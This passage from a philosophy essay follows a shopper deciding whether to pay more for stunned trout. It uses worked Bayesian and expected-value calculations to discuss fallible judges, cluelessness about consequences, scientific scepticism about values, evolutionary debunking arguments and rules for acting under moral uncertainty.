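Ruth might also ask other people, and she can calculate how much their agreement should count. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 that the observer would approve of paying the £2. She consults a retired vet and a parish priest, and both approve. Each matches the observer's verdict 70% of the time, whether or not the observer approves, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one being wrong doesn't make the other more likely to be wrong.

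If the observer would approve, the chance that both judges do is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If it would not, both must be mistaken, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Ruth's new credence is then:

(0.5 × 0.49) / (0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.09) ≈ 0.84

One approving judge would have raised Ruth's probability only to 0.7, and a third would raise it to about 0.93. If the vet and the priest had disagreed, it would have stayed at 0.5. Two quite fallible people can therefore provide fairly strong evidence when they agree. But this depends on each judge being right 70% of the time and on their judgments being independent, and Ruth can't verify either.

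Without known verdicts to check the judges against, Ruth can't use their rate of agreement alone to distinguish good judges from ones who are usually wrong. Two independent judges who are each right 70% of the time will agree in 58% of cases (both right in 49%, both wrong in 9%). Two independent judges who are each right only 30% of the time will also agree in 58% of cases, because they will both be wrong in 49% and both right in 9%.

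Testing them on easy cases instead, such as whether torture is wrong, wouldn't help her tell good judges from bad ones. We call these cases easy because nearly everyone gives the same answer. A person could also get them all right and still have no idea how to answer moral questions about fish.

Independence is doubtful too. If the vet and the priest grew up in the same town, they may both have picked up the local opinion of fish. Suppose that half the time they both repeat that opinion, which matches the observer's 70% of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. Each is still right 70% of the time, but their agreement now raises Ruth's confidence only to 0.75. If they always repeat the local opinion, asking the second judge gives her no new information.

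| The two judges | Ruth's credence after both approve |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 70% of the time | 0.84 |
| Each right 70% of the time, repeating a shared opinion half the time | 0.75 |
| Each right 70% of the time, always repeating a shared opinion | 0.70 |
| Independent, each right 50% of the time | 0.50 |
| Independent, each right 30% of the time | 0.16 |

Almost everyone Ruth could ask eats fish, or grew up among people who did, so she can't expect their opinions to be close to fully independent. The agreement of a thousand people with the same upbringing may be little better evidence than the opinion of one of them. But she can still look for judges with different biases. A trout farmer who would have to buy the stunning equipment has a motive to say that it isn't worth having. If he says that it is, he has overcome his bias, so his opinion is better evidence than the same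 opinion from an animal campaigner, who may only be following her own bias.

Suppose the farmer would endorse stunning 40% of the time if the observer would, and 5% of the time if the observer would not. For the campaigner, the figures are 95% and 80%. By the same arithmetic, the farmer's endorsement alone would raise Ruth's probability that the observer would endorse stunning from 0.5 to about 0.89, while the campaigner's alone would raise it to only 0.54. These percentages are also guesses, but Ruth has some evidence about them, because she can observe how self-interest affects people's judgement on other subjects.

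If she isn't sure how reliable the judges are, she can include that uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose her credence is 0.8 that the vet and the priest are independent and each right 70% of the time, and 0.2 that they are no more reliable than coin flips. When both approve, her credence that the observer would approve rises to about 0.78 instead of 0.84. Including the uncertainty gives her no new evidence, but it keeps her from treating two favorable opinions as proof.

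### Consequences nobody can foresee

Remote facts cause more trouble when we consider how far an act's consequences extend. James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are ignorant of nearly all the consequences of our acts, so consequentialism, which holds that only consequences determine what is right, can't guide anyone. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so non-consequentialists face the problem too. It is especially awkward for anyone trying to guess the verdict of an observer who knows every consequence.

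Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays both people, who then delay others, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is a consequence of helping the lady. The number of people affected probably grows with each generation, although J. J. C. Smart thought such effects die away like ripples on a pond.

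We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. If we toss a coin 100 times, the numbers of heads and tails will differ by about 8 on average. If we toss it 10,000 times, they will differ by about 80. Similarly, the total of many small, independent effects tends to move further from zero as their number grows. The distant effects of helping the old lady will therefore almost certainly outweigh the help itself, for better or worse. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her leads to a better history than walking past.

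Suppose buying the stunned trout does 1 unit of good directly, and its distant effects are either 100 units good or 100 units bad, with equal probability. An observer who judged the purchase by all its effects would approve in the first case and disapprove in the second. Ruth's credence that the observer would approve would be 0.5, however much she learned about trout. But the expected value of buying the fish is 0.5 × 101 + 0.5 × (−99) = 1, the same as it would be without the distant effects.

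Ruth therefore can't do better than a coin toss at guessing whether the observer would be pleased with the whole of history after her purchase. She can still ask how much it would value preventing the trout's pain, or whether it would consider the purchase justified given what she knows. Her credence of 0.6 is about the value of preventing the pain, which distant consequences don't affect.

Lenman objects to setting the two probabilities equal because doing so relies on the principle of indifference, which requires equal credence in possibilities that our evidence doesn't distinguish. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If we know only that a book has a single-coloured cover, the principle gives a credence of 1/2 that it is red when we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/10 when we list ten possible colours. Greaves accepts this but thinks that some restricted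 version must be true, since we rely on one whenever we give a coin of unknown bias a 50% chance of landing heads. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. Greaves's answer is persuasive because someone who gave the first story a credence of 0.9 could give no reason for it.

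In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Burch-Brown replies to Lenman differently, arguing that statistical theory gives us good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though we don't know most of their effects. Dorsey's *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012) argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world. An Effective Altruism Forum essay that shares the title of Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, similarly holds that we can ask what matters before asking whether we can track it. Dorsey and the essay help defend the observer as a standard, but they don't make its verdicts easier to estimate.

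Greaves calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness and thinks a different kind, complex cluelessness, is a real problem. It arises when we have some reasons to think one act's indirect effects will tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. The usual estimates count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population for decades, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Those arguments are not symmetrical, so no principle of indifference justifies treating them as equally strong.

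Something like this may be true of the trout. If Ruth pays the extra £2, more farms might install stunning equipment, which would spare many fish a painful death. Or the label might make shoppers feel comfortable about eating fish, so that farms raise and kill far more of them. Suppose again that the indirect effects are worth plus or minus 100 units. If Ruth gives the good outcome a probability of 0.52, the expected value of her purchase is 1 + 0.52 × 100 − 0.48 × 100 = 5. If she gives it 0.48, the expected value is −3. Whether she should buy the fish therefore depends on a difference of four percentage points, and she has no good way of telling which probability is right.

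Greaves suggests that a person in this position might reasonably have a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Ruth would then have every probability from 0.48 to 0.52, and which trout is better would depend on which of these she used. Greaves tentatively prefers to say that it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible. Saying that Ruth may buy either would make her choice like picking between two identical tins of soup, which bothers nobody, whereas many people feel deeply uneasy about choices such as the one about bed nets. Greaves also takes seriously the reply that a rational person settles on one probability and acts on it.

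Complex cluelessness prevents Ruth from moving directly from her estimate of what the trout's pain is worth to a verdict on the purchase, though it doesn't affect the estimate itself. Asking whether the observer would think her justified doesn't fully solve the problem, because the observer would have to decide what her evidence supports, which may not be any particular number. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is worse than Greaves believes. If so, Ruth should also be less confident that the more distant effects of her purchase balance out.

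Greaves notes, however, that people face complex cluelessness whenever they choose a degree course or wonder whether to give up caffeine, and that most of them manage without much anguish. Ruth can also try to reduce her cluelessness. Whether shoppers eat more fish once a label has reassured them is an ordinary empirical question, and a supermarket's sales figures might help answer it.

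## What scientific scepticism allows a person to say about values

A scientific sceptic would approve of Ruth checking a supermarket's sales figures. He might object to her credence of 0.6, because nobody can ever check it against the observer's verdict. Whether he should object depends on what scientific scepticism requires, and the people who built the movement disagree about that.

### What scientific sceptics doubt

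Paul Kurtz, an American philosopher, helped found the Committee for the Scientific Investigation of Claims of the Paranormal (CSICOP) in 1976. *Affirmations of the New Skepticism* (Helland, 2009) reprints a list of principles he later wrote, taken from *Skeptical Inquirer*. Kurtz won't reject any claim before investigating it, but he insists that people put their claims in testable form, and he places most of the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim.

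Steven Novella and David Bloomberg, who each ran a local sceptics' group, draw tighter limits in *Scientific Skepticism, CSICOP and the Local Groups* (1999). They define scientific scepticism as dealing only with testable claims, roughly those that some possible observation would count against. Their example of an untestable claim is the old creationist argument that God made the world look exactly as if it had evolved over four billion years. Any possible fossil would fit this claim, so evidence can never rule it out. They think scientists can only be agnostic about such claims.

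*"Testable Claims" is Not a "Religious Exemption"* (Loxton, 2013) describes how sceptics exposed Peter Popoff, a faith healer who seemed to know by miracle the names and illnesses of people in his audience. In 1986 the magician James Randi guessed that Popoff's staff collected this information beforehand, so he sent in volunteers who gave false names and details. Popoff called them out by their false names. One of Randi's colleagues then bumped into Popoff and saw a device in his left ear. At a show in San Francisco the following week, the team found the radio frequency and recorded Popoff's wife secretly passing him the details. Randi played the recording on national television, and Popoff declared bankruptcy in 1987. The investigators did this without having to argue about whether miracles are possible. They didn't test whether it is wrong to deceive sick people for money, although they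 presumably investigated partly because they thought it was.

Some sceptics have much wider doubts. Pyrrho of Elis, in ancient Greece, suspended judgement about everything. Hazlett's *Skepticism* repeats an old story that Pyrrho took no precautions against carts, precipices or dogs, and came to no harm only because his friends followed him around. In *Paul Kurtz*, a 2006 interview on the podcast Point of Inquiry, Kurtz calls this complete scepticism and says that nobody can live that way. He contrasts it with the milder scepticism of Hume, who could find no ultimate basis for knowledge but still played cards with his friends. Kurtz's own scepticism treats doubt as the start of an inquiry that can end in reliable knowledge. A Pyrrhonian Ruth would suspend judgement about whether trout feel pain as well as about whether their pain matters, whereas a scientific sceptic will provisionally accept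 the morphine experiments if they hold up.

Moral scepticism is the doubt that anybody has moral knowledge. A person can hold it without being a scientific sceptic, or be a scientific sceptic without holding it. For example, someone who rejects astrology may be certain that cruelty is wrong. Moral sceptics also needn't agree with the error theorists, nihilists and others who, according to Philosophy Now's *Whither Morality*, hold that there is, in effect, no morality. They can think that there may well be moral truths and still doubt that we have any way of finding them.

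### How far the method extends

Kurtz wanted sceptics to examine politics, economics, religion and ethics as well as ghosts. He argued in *The new skepticism* (Kurtz, 1992) that ethics, like science, has objective standards for judging truth claims, and his later list of principles includes the claim that rational inquiry can help people test their moral values. This is in tension with his demand for testable claims, since he doesn't say what observation would count against a moral value. He may have been thinking of consequences, such as whether a policy reduces suffering. One can test that, but only someone who already wants less suffering will take the result as a test of whether the policy is good.

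Loxton leaves values out of scientific scepticism because he writes that sceptics can't demonstrate that we ought to put liberty above the common good, that gay marriage is morally good, or that Kirk is better than Picard. He has strong opinions about such things and will fight for them, but he thinks it would be dishonest to promote them as science. Novella separates values from empirical questions in much the same way in NeuroLogica Blog's *Bigfoot Skeptics, New Atheists, Politics and Religion* (2013). He treats the effects of circumcision on a patient's health as an empirical question, but considers it a value judgement whether those effects make the practice worthwhile.

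The limit doesn't keep sceptics out of moral controversies altogether. After a conference panel on diversity, Loxton agreed that disputes about values include plenty of testable claims, which sceptics can check without taking sides on the rest (*The Surprising Twists of TAM9's Diversity Panel*, 2011). He also has a practical reason for neutrality, which is that a group that takes sides on values puts off people who disagree, just as a club for people who love toast would put off vegetarians if members also had to love sausages.

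The biologist PZ Myers, replying to Novella in January 2013, saw the limit as an excuse for avoiding uncomfortable subjects. He asked whether sceptics really believe that there is no evidence-based argument against slavery. He argued that every field has values in it. Campaigners against quack medicine take for granted that it is good to heal people, and use evidence to find which treatments do so. He saw no reason why sceptics couldn't work the same way in politics. He added that people who refuse to address an inequity help to maintain it.

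The comparison with medicine is a good reply to anyone who would exclude a whole subject because it involves values, but Novella is willing to examine the evidence on gun control and abortion. The slavery example also proves less than Myers wants. Evidence can refute much of what slaveholders said about Africans, as John Newton hoped his own evidence would. But a slaveholder who accepted every fact about his captives and still preferred the profit would not be making a factual mistake. He would be rejecting the value Myers starts from, that people have a right to live as they choose within practical limits.

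Both sides rely on values. Madison, in *On Loxton, Myers, and the Scope of Skepticism*, points out that sceptics think knowledge is worth pursuing and that sound methods matter more than any particular conclusion. When a reader questioned him, Loxton similarly acknowledged that the field rests on a few shared values, essentially that it is good to investigate mysteries and tell the public what one finds. Jim Lippard, another writer in the movement, goes further in *A few comments on the nature and scope of skepticism*. He argues that sceptics can't use their method to fully evaluate their own reasons for being sceptics, because those reasons probably include values.

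Much of this dispute is about what organisations should do. In a note he added to an old letter in 2007, Lippard (1999) doubts that testability clearly separates science from non-science, but still thinks sceptics' groups would be sensible to stick to claims that evidence could refute. Ruth can't set aside the question of whether fish matter, as a group can, because she has to buy one of the two trout.

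### Whether a sceptic can hold values

One answer is that scientific scepticism has no bearing on values. A 2013 post on Skeptic Ink, a network of sceptics' blogs, defends this view by arguing that a scientific sceptic who condemns an atrocity does so as a utilitarian, a humanist or even a believer in divine commands. He is doing scientific scepticism when he shows that a homeopathic remedy works no better than a placebo, but he is doing ethics when he condemns a company that knows this and sells the remedy anyway.

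This correctly describes which conclusions can be presented as scientific, but it doesn't help Ruth decide how to hold her values. A man could follow it and demand controlled trials of a cold remedy while treating his first reaction to a dying fish as beyond question. He can still practise many sceptical habits without a laboratory, such as asking what would change his mind and being suspicious of conclusions that happen to save him money. The same post recommends something like this, since it calls for appropriate reasons in ethics as well as in science.

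A stricter sceptic might say that we shouldn't hold untestable values at all. When Novella (2010) defended agnosticism about untestable claims in *Science and Religion*, a reader proposed treating such claims as false for practical purposes. Novella replied that untestable doesn't mean false. But he thinks it reasonable to conclude that any belief in the unknowable is arbitrary, because most people believe what their parents and culture taught them. He considers this a philosophical view, not a scientific one. Ruth probably got most of her views about fish in the same way, so the conclusion is uncomfortable for her.

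But the stricter rule applies to both sides of her question. If the claim that the trout's pain gives her a reason to pay £2 is untestable, so is the claim that it gives her no reason. She can't treat both claims as false without contradicting herself.

The stricter sceptic can answer that some claims have a natural default. Sceptics often mention Carl Sagan's story of a dragon in a garage that turns out to be invisible, floating and heatless. Since nobody can tell the difference between this dragon and no dragon, people sensibly act as if the garage were empty. Perhaps Ruth should likewise act as if she had no reason to spare the trout. But then she should also act as if she had no reason to save £2, since nobody has tested that value either. To find out whether she can know any moral truths, the philosopher Catherine Wilson begins by trying to see the world without any values. She has to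 suppose that nothing is really beautiful or ugly, right or wrong, although she admits that she constantly judges her own food for taste and value for money. From this standpoint, the cheaper trout is no better a buy than the more expensive one, so Ruth has no default choice comparable to treating the garage as empty.

Suspending judgement won't help a person for long, because she eventually has to act. As one of Loxton's readers remarked, sooner or later people have to hire either a dowser or a geologist.

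Lippard also argues against the stricter rule that sceptics may hold only what empirical science establishes. Under that rule, they could describe other people's morals and work out how to achieve given ends, but they couldn't endorse any basic values, including the ones that make them sceptics. Unless they think their own commitment to scepticism is unreasonable, they must accept that it can be reasonable to believe more than science establishes. This argument seems decisive against a ban on untestable values, but it doesn't settle how confident to be in them.

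Sam Harris argues in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that values are about the well-being of conscious creatures, and that well-being depends on facts about brains and the world, so scientists could in principle find answers to moral questions. He pictures a landscape in which height represents well-being. It may have many peaks, because quite different ways of life could be equally good. To defend his starting point, he asks readers to imagine a world in which every conscious creature suffers as much as possible for as long as possible. If the word "bad" applies to anything, he says, it applies to that world. He also argues that a science of well-being is possible for the same reason medicine is, even though health is hard to define and we can't prove to a determined doubter that it is worth having.

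On Harris's view, Ruth's question is empirical and only very difficult to answer. She needs to know how much the stunning benefits the trout and how much the £2 would have benefited her.

In *Uncle Eric on scientism*, the biologist Jerry Coyne (2012) accepts that we can in principle discover what promotes well-being, but says it is an opinion that the best society is the one with the most well-being. He repeats Dostoevsky's question about whether it would be right to kill one innocent child to save millions, and doesn't know the answer. He also doesn't know how to weigh different forms of well-being against one another.

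Michael Shermer endorses Harris's programme in Scientific American's *The Science of Right and Wrong* but asks how it would resolve a conflict over taxes. Liberals and conservatives might live happily in different ways until a majority passes laws that make everyone else help pay for its welfare programmes. Shermer doubts that more data would end that argument.

Harris's imaginary world of universal agony supports a weaker conclusion than he needs. Almost every moral theory implies that such a world is bad, so agreeing with him about it doesn't settle whether we should maximise total well-being or help the worst off first, or whether a trout's pain counts as much as an equal amount of human pain. The comparison with health has a similar weakness. If a drug gives patients four more months of life but makes those months more painful, researchers can measure the extra time and the pain, but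 those measurements don't determine whether a patient should take the drug. Harris is right that a lot of moral disagreement is about facts, but even with a complete set of measurements, Ruth would still have to decide how much each outcome matters.

### Dividing a value claim into three

Coyne uses abortion to show the limits of what facts can settle. Some people think abortion is wrong because fetuses feel pain. Scientists can in principle find out whether they do, but whether it is wrong to cause that pain when the mother wants the abortion remains a matter of opinion. Coyne doesn't discuss how people would judge abortion if they knew whether fetuses feel pain. That is a psychological question, separate from both the facts about fetuses and the moral opinion, and researchers can investigate at least some of it.

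Ruth's claim that it is worth £2 to prevent the trout's pain divides in the same way.

She can ask for ordinary evidence about the facts of the case, such as how long an unstunned trout stays conscious or how often the farm's equipment fails. If it fails half the time, her £2 prevents, on average, half as much pain as she thought. Whether the trout is in pain is also a factual question, though researchers can test it only indirectly.

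How people react as they become better informed is partly testable. Suppose Ruth plans an experiment in which some shoppers, chosen at random, learn a great deal about how trout die. If the ideal observer would think it worth £2 to prevent the pain, she gives a 70% chance that the informed shoppers will be more willing to pay than the others. If the observer would think otherwise, she gives this result a 40% chance. She starts with a credence of 0.6 that the observer would approve. If the informed shoppers are more willing, it becomes:

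(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 0.72

If they aren't, it becomes:

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.43

The 70% and 40% are guesses, but Ruth has said in advance which result would count against her, as sceptics ask astrologers to do. The test is only partial because she still has to extrapolate from well-informed shoppers to the omniscient observer.

No experiment can test whether Ruth should defer to the idealised reaction. Even if researchers somehow proved that every fully informed and impartial person would think the pain worth £2 to prevent, she could still ask why she should care. A survey might show that 90% of people defer to better-informed judges, but those people might be wrong to defer. She can only consider arguments, which can be better or worse but aren't predictions. One is Taliaferro's point that it is odd to condemn an act you would approve of if you were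 less biased and knew more.

Scientific evidence can't settle how much a fact matters morally, so it can't prove that eating trout is wrong or that it is acceptable. An animal campaigner who cites nerve recordings as proof that it is wrong has good evidence about the facts but treats it as evidence of their moral importance. A fish farmer may correctly reply that science can't prove it wrong, but he makes a mistake if he concludes from this that there is nothing wrong with eating trout.

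### What Ruth can say

A person can therefore be a scientific sceptic and still act on a guess about an ideal observer. She demands evidence for the factual parts of her claim, holds the rest as a provisional estimate, and doesn't claim that any observer exists. Ruth might tell her fishmonger that there is decent evidence trout feel pain, and that her best guess is that a fully informed and impartial judge would think preventing that pain was worth £2. She might add that she takes such a judge's opinion seriously but can't prove that the fishmonger should. She shouldn't tell him that science requires him to stop selling the cheaper fish. Loxton says sceptics use the word "pseudoscientists" for people who claim scientific authority for their unscientific beliefs.

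Her position also limits how she can respond when the evidence goes against her. Novella describes how believers can protect their belief in Bigfoot by deciding that it is immune to all investigation, but then they can no longer claim to have evidence for it. Suppose Ruth learned that the stunning equipment had never worked. She could still value buying the more expensive trout as a way of showing respect for fish, but she should admit that she has changed her reason.

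It seems reasonable for Ruth to vote according to her estimate, even when other people bear the burden, as long as she is honest about which parts of it rest on evidence. Novella thinks that someone who believes in an undetectable dragon holds that belief as a matter of faith and mustn't impose it on others, but discusses value judgements separately, and they do need a different rule. If the dragon rule covered them, Ruth couldn't support a law requiring fish farms to stun their trout, and nobody could support a law against fake cures. A law against fake cures depends on the untestable judgement that companies shouldn't cheat sick people, yet Novella counts consumer protection among the common goals of sceptics.

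### A judge as hard to detect as a god

A sceptic may complain that Ruth has only replaced an undetectable god with an undetectable judge. Firth's remark that any plausible description of the observer will partly describe God doesn't help her.

She can reply that she isn't claiming the judge exists. A physics teacher can work out how a ball would roll on a frictionless surface without believing that such a surface exists. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Physicists can make surfaces smoother and watch the ball's motion get closer to the prediction, but we don't know that people's reactions will get closer to anything as we give them more information about trout.

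It matters more whether evidence can change a person's guess than whether he believes the judge exists. An atheist could say that he acts on what a loving god would want if there were one, and his guesses might be no easier to check than a believer's. Ruth's credence would fall to 0.43 if her experiment went badly. If the atheist would also revise his guesses in response to evidence, a sceptic would have no more reason to object to him than to Ruth.

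The comparison with religion does reveal a danger, though. *Believers' Estimates of God's Beliefs Are More Egocentric than Estimates of Other People's Beliefs* (Epley, Converse, Delbosc and colleagues, 2009) found that religious people's opinions on controversial issues were closer to their estimates of God's opinions than to their estimates of other people's. When the experiments shifted participants' own opinions, for instance by having them give a speech against their view on the death penalty, their estimates of God's opinion shifted too. The experiments were about God, but an imaginary observer seems just as likely to agree with whoever imagines it. Ruth should be suspicious if the observer shares all her opinions.

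### The value of evidence

Ruth accepts claims about the world only as far as testable evidence supports them. A critic may ask what testable evidence supports that rule, or point out that the rule itself expresses a value.

Coyne answers the related complaint that science can't prove its own ability to find the truth by arguing that its success in curing diseases, building computers and putting people on the Moon justifies scientists' assumptions. This is a good answer to someone who doubts that scientific methods are reliable, but it doesn't show that the demand for evidence is free of values, because these achievements count as success only for people who want to know things or be cured of disease.

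The critic is therefore right that Ruth's rule depends on values. But the rule applies only to claims about the world. If it applied to values too, it would exclude itself. Ruth is willing to hold untestable values as provisional estimates, and the value of evidence can be one of them. Nobody can begin to inquire without some such commitment. Loxton observes that although astronomy is neutral about social justice, an astronomy lecture may still have a wheelchair ramp. The organisers have to decide whether to provide one, even if they decide by doing nothing.

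Ruth has no argument that would move someone with no interest in evidence. She can't appeal to the ideal observer, because she would already be assuming that it is better to judge with knowledge than without it. But such people are rare. A man who dismisses every study of vaccines may still look both ways before he crosses the road. If he doesn't, he will need friends to keep him safe, as Pyrrho reportedly did.

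### Evolution and moral truth

If natural selection shaped our moral reactions, we may wonder why we should trust them. Ruse (2009) opens *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* with a line from 1985 in which he and the biologist Edward O. Wilson call ethics an illusion that natural selection gave us to make us cooperate. People who care for their children and return favours tend to leave more descendants, so we would expect people to approve of both whether or not there are moral truths.

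Sharon Street poses a dilemma for moral realists in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, and asks how this influence relates to the moral truths realists believe in.

If natural selection pushed our values in directions unrelated to the truth about what is valuable, they would have ended up near that truth only by a remarkable coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your course.

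If there is a relation between moral truths and how our values evolved, the obvious one is that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect those truths. Street thinks this is poor science. We can explain why people value their children by saying that parents who did so had more surviving descendants. Saying that they also noticed that children are valuable adds nothing to the explanation. Eyesight is different, because we can't explain how seeing a cliff helped our ancestors without mentioning that there was a cliff.

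Realists have looked for a less direct relation between evolution and moral truth. David Enoch argued in 2010 that because survival is at least somewhat good, and selection favours attitudes that promote it, selection will tend to favour attitudes that are roughly correct, without anyone having to detect a moral truth. Street's defenders can object that evolved creatures would believe survival is good whether or not it is, so Enoch is relying on one of the judgements in dispute. Enoch can answer that we can't defend any of our basic ways of forming beliefs without relying on some of them, just as we use our eyes to read the results of eye tests. Both points seem fair. Enoch shows that a realist can coherently regard her moral judgements as reliable, but his argument won't reassure someone who already doubts that they are.

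Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer proposed another reply in 2012, which is more relevant to an impartial observer. Natural selection explains why people favour their relatives and those who can repay them, but it doesn't easily explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore think people must have reached this belief by reasoning. If so, evolution gives us less reason to distrust it. Guy Kahane answered in 2014 that an impartial person still needs a view about what is good for people, and that evolution can readily explain why creatures like us think pain is bad. We may therefore still have reason to distrust the observer's dislike of pain, even if we can trust its impartiality.

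Street concludes that realism is false. If value depends on how we respond, there was no independent truth for our ancestors to miss. On this view, evolution helped determine what we value and so, in part, what is valuable. This answers the dilemma, but it brings back Lewis's worry about seasickness. Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A fully informed, calm and otherwise normal observer from such a species might agree with them. A defender of response-dependence can say that our own observers would still condemn the killing, but she can't say that the other species' observers are wrong.

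Ruth doesn't need to decide who is right, and the argument makes little difference to her estimate. She had divided her credence equally between the view that the observer reveals value and the view that it creates value, and her overall credence that preventing the pain is worth £2 was 0.59. Suppose Street convinces her that an observer with human reactions couldn't detect independent moral truths. On the view that the observer reveals value, its verdict would then give her no evidence, and she might go back to 0.5. Her overall credence would become 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55, a small change partly because Street's argument doesn't affect the other view. But if evolution has made all of Ruth's moral reactions unreliable, she may have no good reason for 0.5 or any other number on the view that value is independent of them.

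Evolution may also have distorted Ruth's guess about the observer, whichever view is correct. People seem to respond to crying and to faces they can read, and a suffocating trout doesn't cry or have a face people can read. An observer that vividly imagined what the trout was going through wouldn't need these signals, so it might care more than Ruth does. She could raise her estimate of how much it cares a little for this reason, but evolutionary explanations like this are easy to invent, and a scientific sceptic would want evidence for this one first.

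## What it means to act on a best guess

Suppose Ruth has a credence of 0.6 that the observer would think it worth £2 to prevent the trout's pain. She still has to pick a fish, and "act on your best guess" could mean several things. The most obvious is that she should do whatever the observer would most probably favour. That would be terrible advice for some doctors, though it sounds sensible for choosing a fish.

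### A doctor with three drugs

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure John completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a complete cure a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and John's death −100, where utility is a measure of how good an outcome is. It treats the relief from drug A as certain, and B and C as equally likely to be the cure. The expected utility of drug A is then 90. For B, and equally for C, it is:

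0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0

Jill should clearly prescribe drug A. But an omniscient doctor would never prescribe it, because she would know which of the other two drugs was the cure. If Jill tried to guess what the omniscient doctor would do, she would have to choose between B and C at random, and a doctor who treated all such patients this way would kill about half of them. With these utilities, B would be the better choice only if Jill were more than 95% sure it was the cure.

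Jill therefore shouldn't try to do what an omniscient observer would do in her place, just as the furious squash player shouldn't try to shake hands. She can still use the observer to value the outcomes, including, in principle, how much worse it is to die than to go on itching, but she has to get the probabilities from her own evidence. An observer could also judge whether Jill was justified given what she knew, but it would need a rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is what we are looking for.

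Philosophers distinguish senses of "ought" in cases like Jill's. In the fact-relative sense, which depends on all the facts, including those she doesn't know, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure. In the evidence-relative sense, which depends on what her evidence supports, she ought to prescribe drug A. The evidence-relative sense is the one that matters for praise and blame here, since we would blame Jill for prescribing B even if it happened to cure John. It is also the only one of the two she can use, because she doesn't know which drug is the cure.

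"Ought" also has a belief-relative sense, which depends on what the person believes. If a dream convinced Jill that B was the cure, she ought to prescribe B in this sense, though her evidence would still favour A. Some philosophers think "ought" has only one proper sense and argue about which it is, while others accept several. Accepting several seems harmless for practical purposes, since Jill can wonder which drug would really be best and still need to know what to prescribe.

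MacAskill and colleagues describe a moral counterpart of Jill's case. Susan has a drug and two patients, a human and a chimpanzee. She has a credence of 0.5 that the chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value and 0.5 that it has significant value. Giving the whole drug to either patient would be permissible on one of these views and extremely wrong on the other. Splitting it would be slightly wrong on both, so she is certain that it is wrong, but MacAskill and colleagues think she should do it.

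That may seem strange for a conscientious person to do. Michael Zimmerman has defended the principle that such a person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues think people confuse this with a weaker and more plausible principle, that she never does what she believes to be wrong instead of something she believes to be right. Susan doesn't violate the weaker principle, because she doesn't believe any option is right, and each alternative has only an even chance of being so. This reply seems correct, and anyone who agrees that Jill should prescribe drug A has reason to accept it.

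### Three rules and £20,000

Suppose Ruth becomes treasurer of a village trust that owns a care home and a trout farm. The trust has £20,000 to spend. She could replace the care home's failing boiler, or buy equipment to stun the farm's trout before slaughter. Or she could repair the boiler and buy second-hand stunning equipment, which would help the residents nearly as much as a new boiler and the trout nearly as much as new equipment.

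Ruth knows what each option would achieve, but she has three hypotheses about what the observer would value. She has a credence of 0.40 that it would give trout no weight, 0.35 that it would mind their pain but not a painless death, and 0.25 that it would mind both. The farm will kill the same number of trout whatever she buys, so the last two hypotheses have the same implications for how to spend the money, though they would have different implications for whether to close the farm.

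The table shows the choiceworthiness of each option under each hypothesis, meaning how strong the reasons for it are according to that view.

| Option | Trout have no weight (0.40) | Pain matters, death doesn't (0.35) | Pain and death both matter (0.25) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new boiler | 10 | −20 | −20 | −8 |
| B: new stunning equipment | −20 | 10 | 10 | −2 |
| C: repair and second-hand equipment | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.4 |

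My Favourite Theory is the rule that a person should follow the moral view in which she has the most credence. Edward Gracely defended it in 1996. Many people seem to live by something like it. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that they call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and then try to do what their theory prescribes. Ruth has the most credence in the hypothesis that trout have no moral weight, so under My Favourite Theory she should buy the new boiler.

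Under My Favourite Option, she should choose whatever is most likely to be best. The boiler is best under a hypothesis with a credence of 0.40. New stunning equipment is best under the other two, which have a combined credence of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, so she should buy the equipment.

The remaining rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of an option's choiceworthiness across moral views, each weighted by its credence:

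EC(A) = Σ P(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here A is the option, the Tᵢ are the moral views, P(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in a view, and CWᵢ(A) is how choiceworthy the option is according to that view. For Ruth, the Tᵢ are her hypotheses about the observer. Her calculations are:

New boiler: 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × (−20) + 0.25 × (−20) = −8

New stunning equipment: 0.40 × (−20) + 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = −2

Repair and second-hand equipment: 0.40 × 9 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.25 × 8 = 8.4

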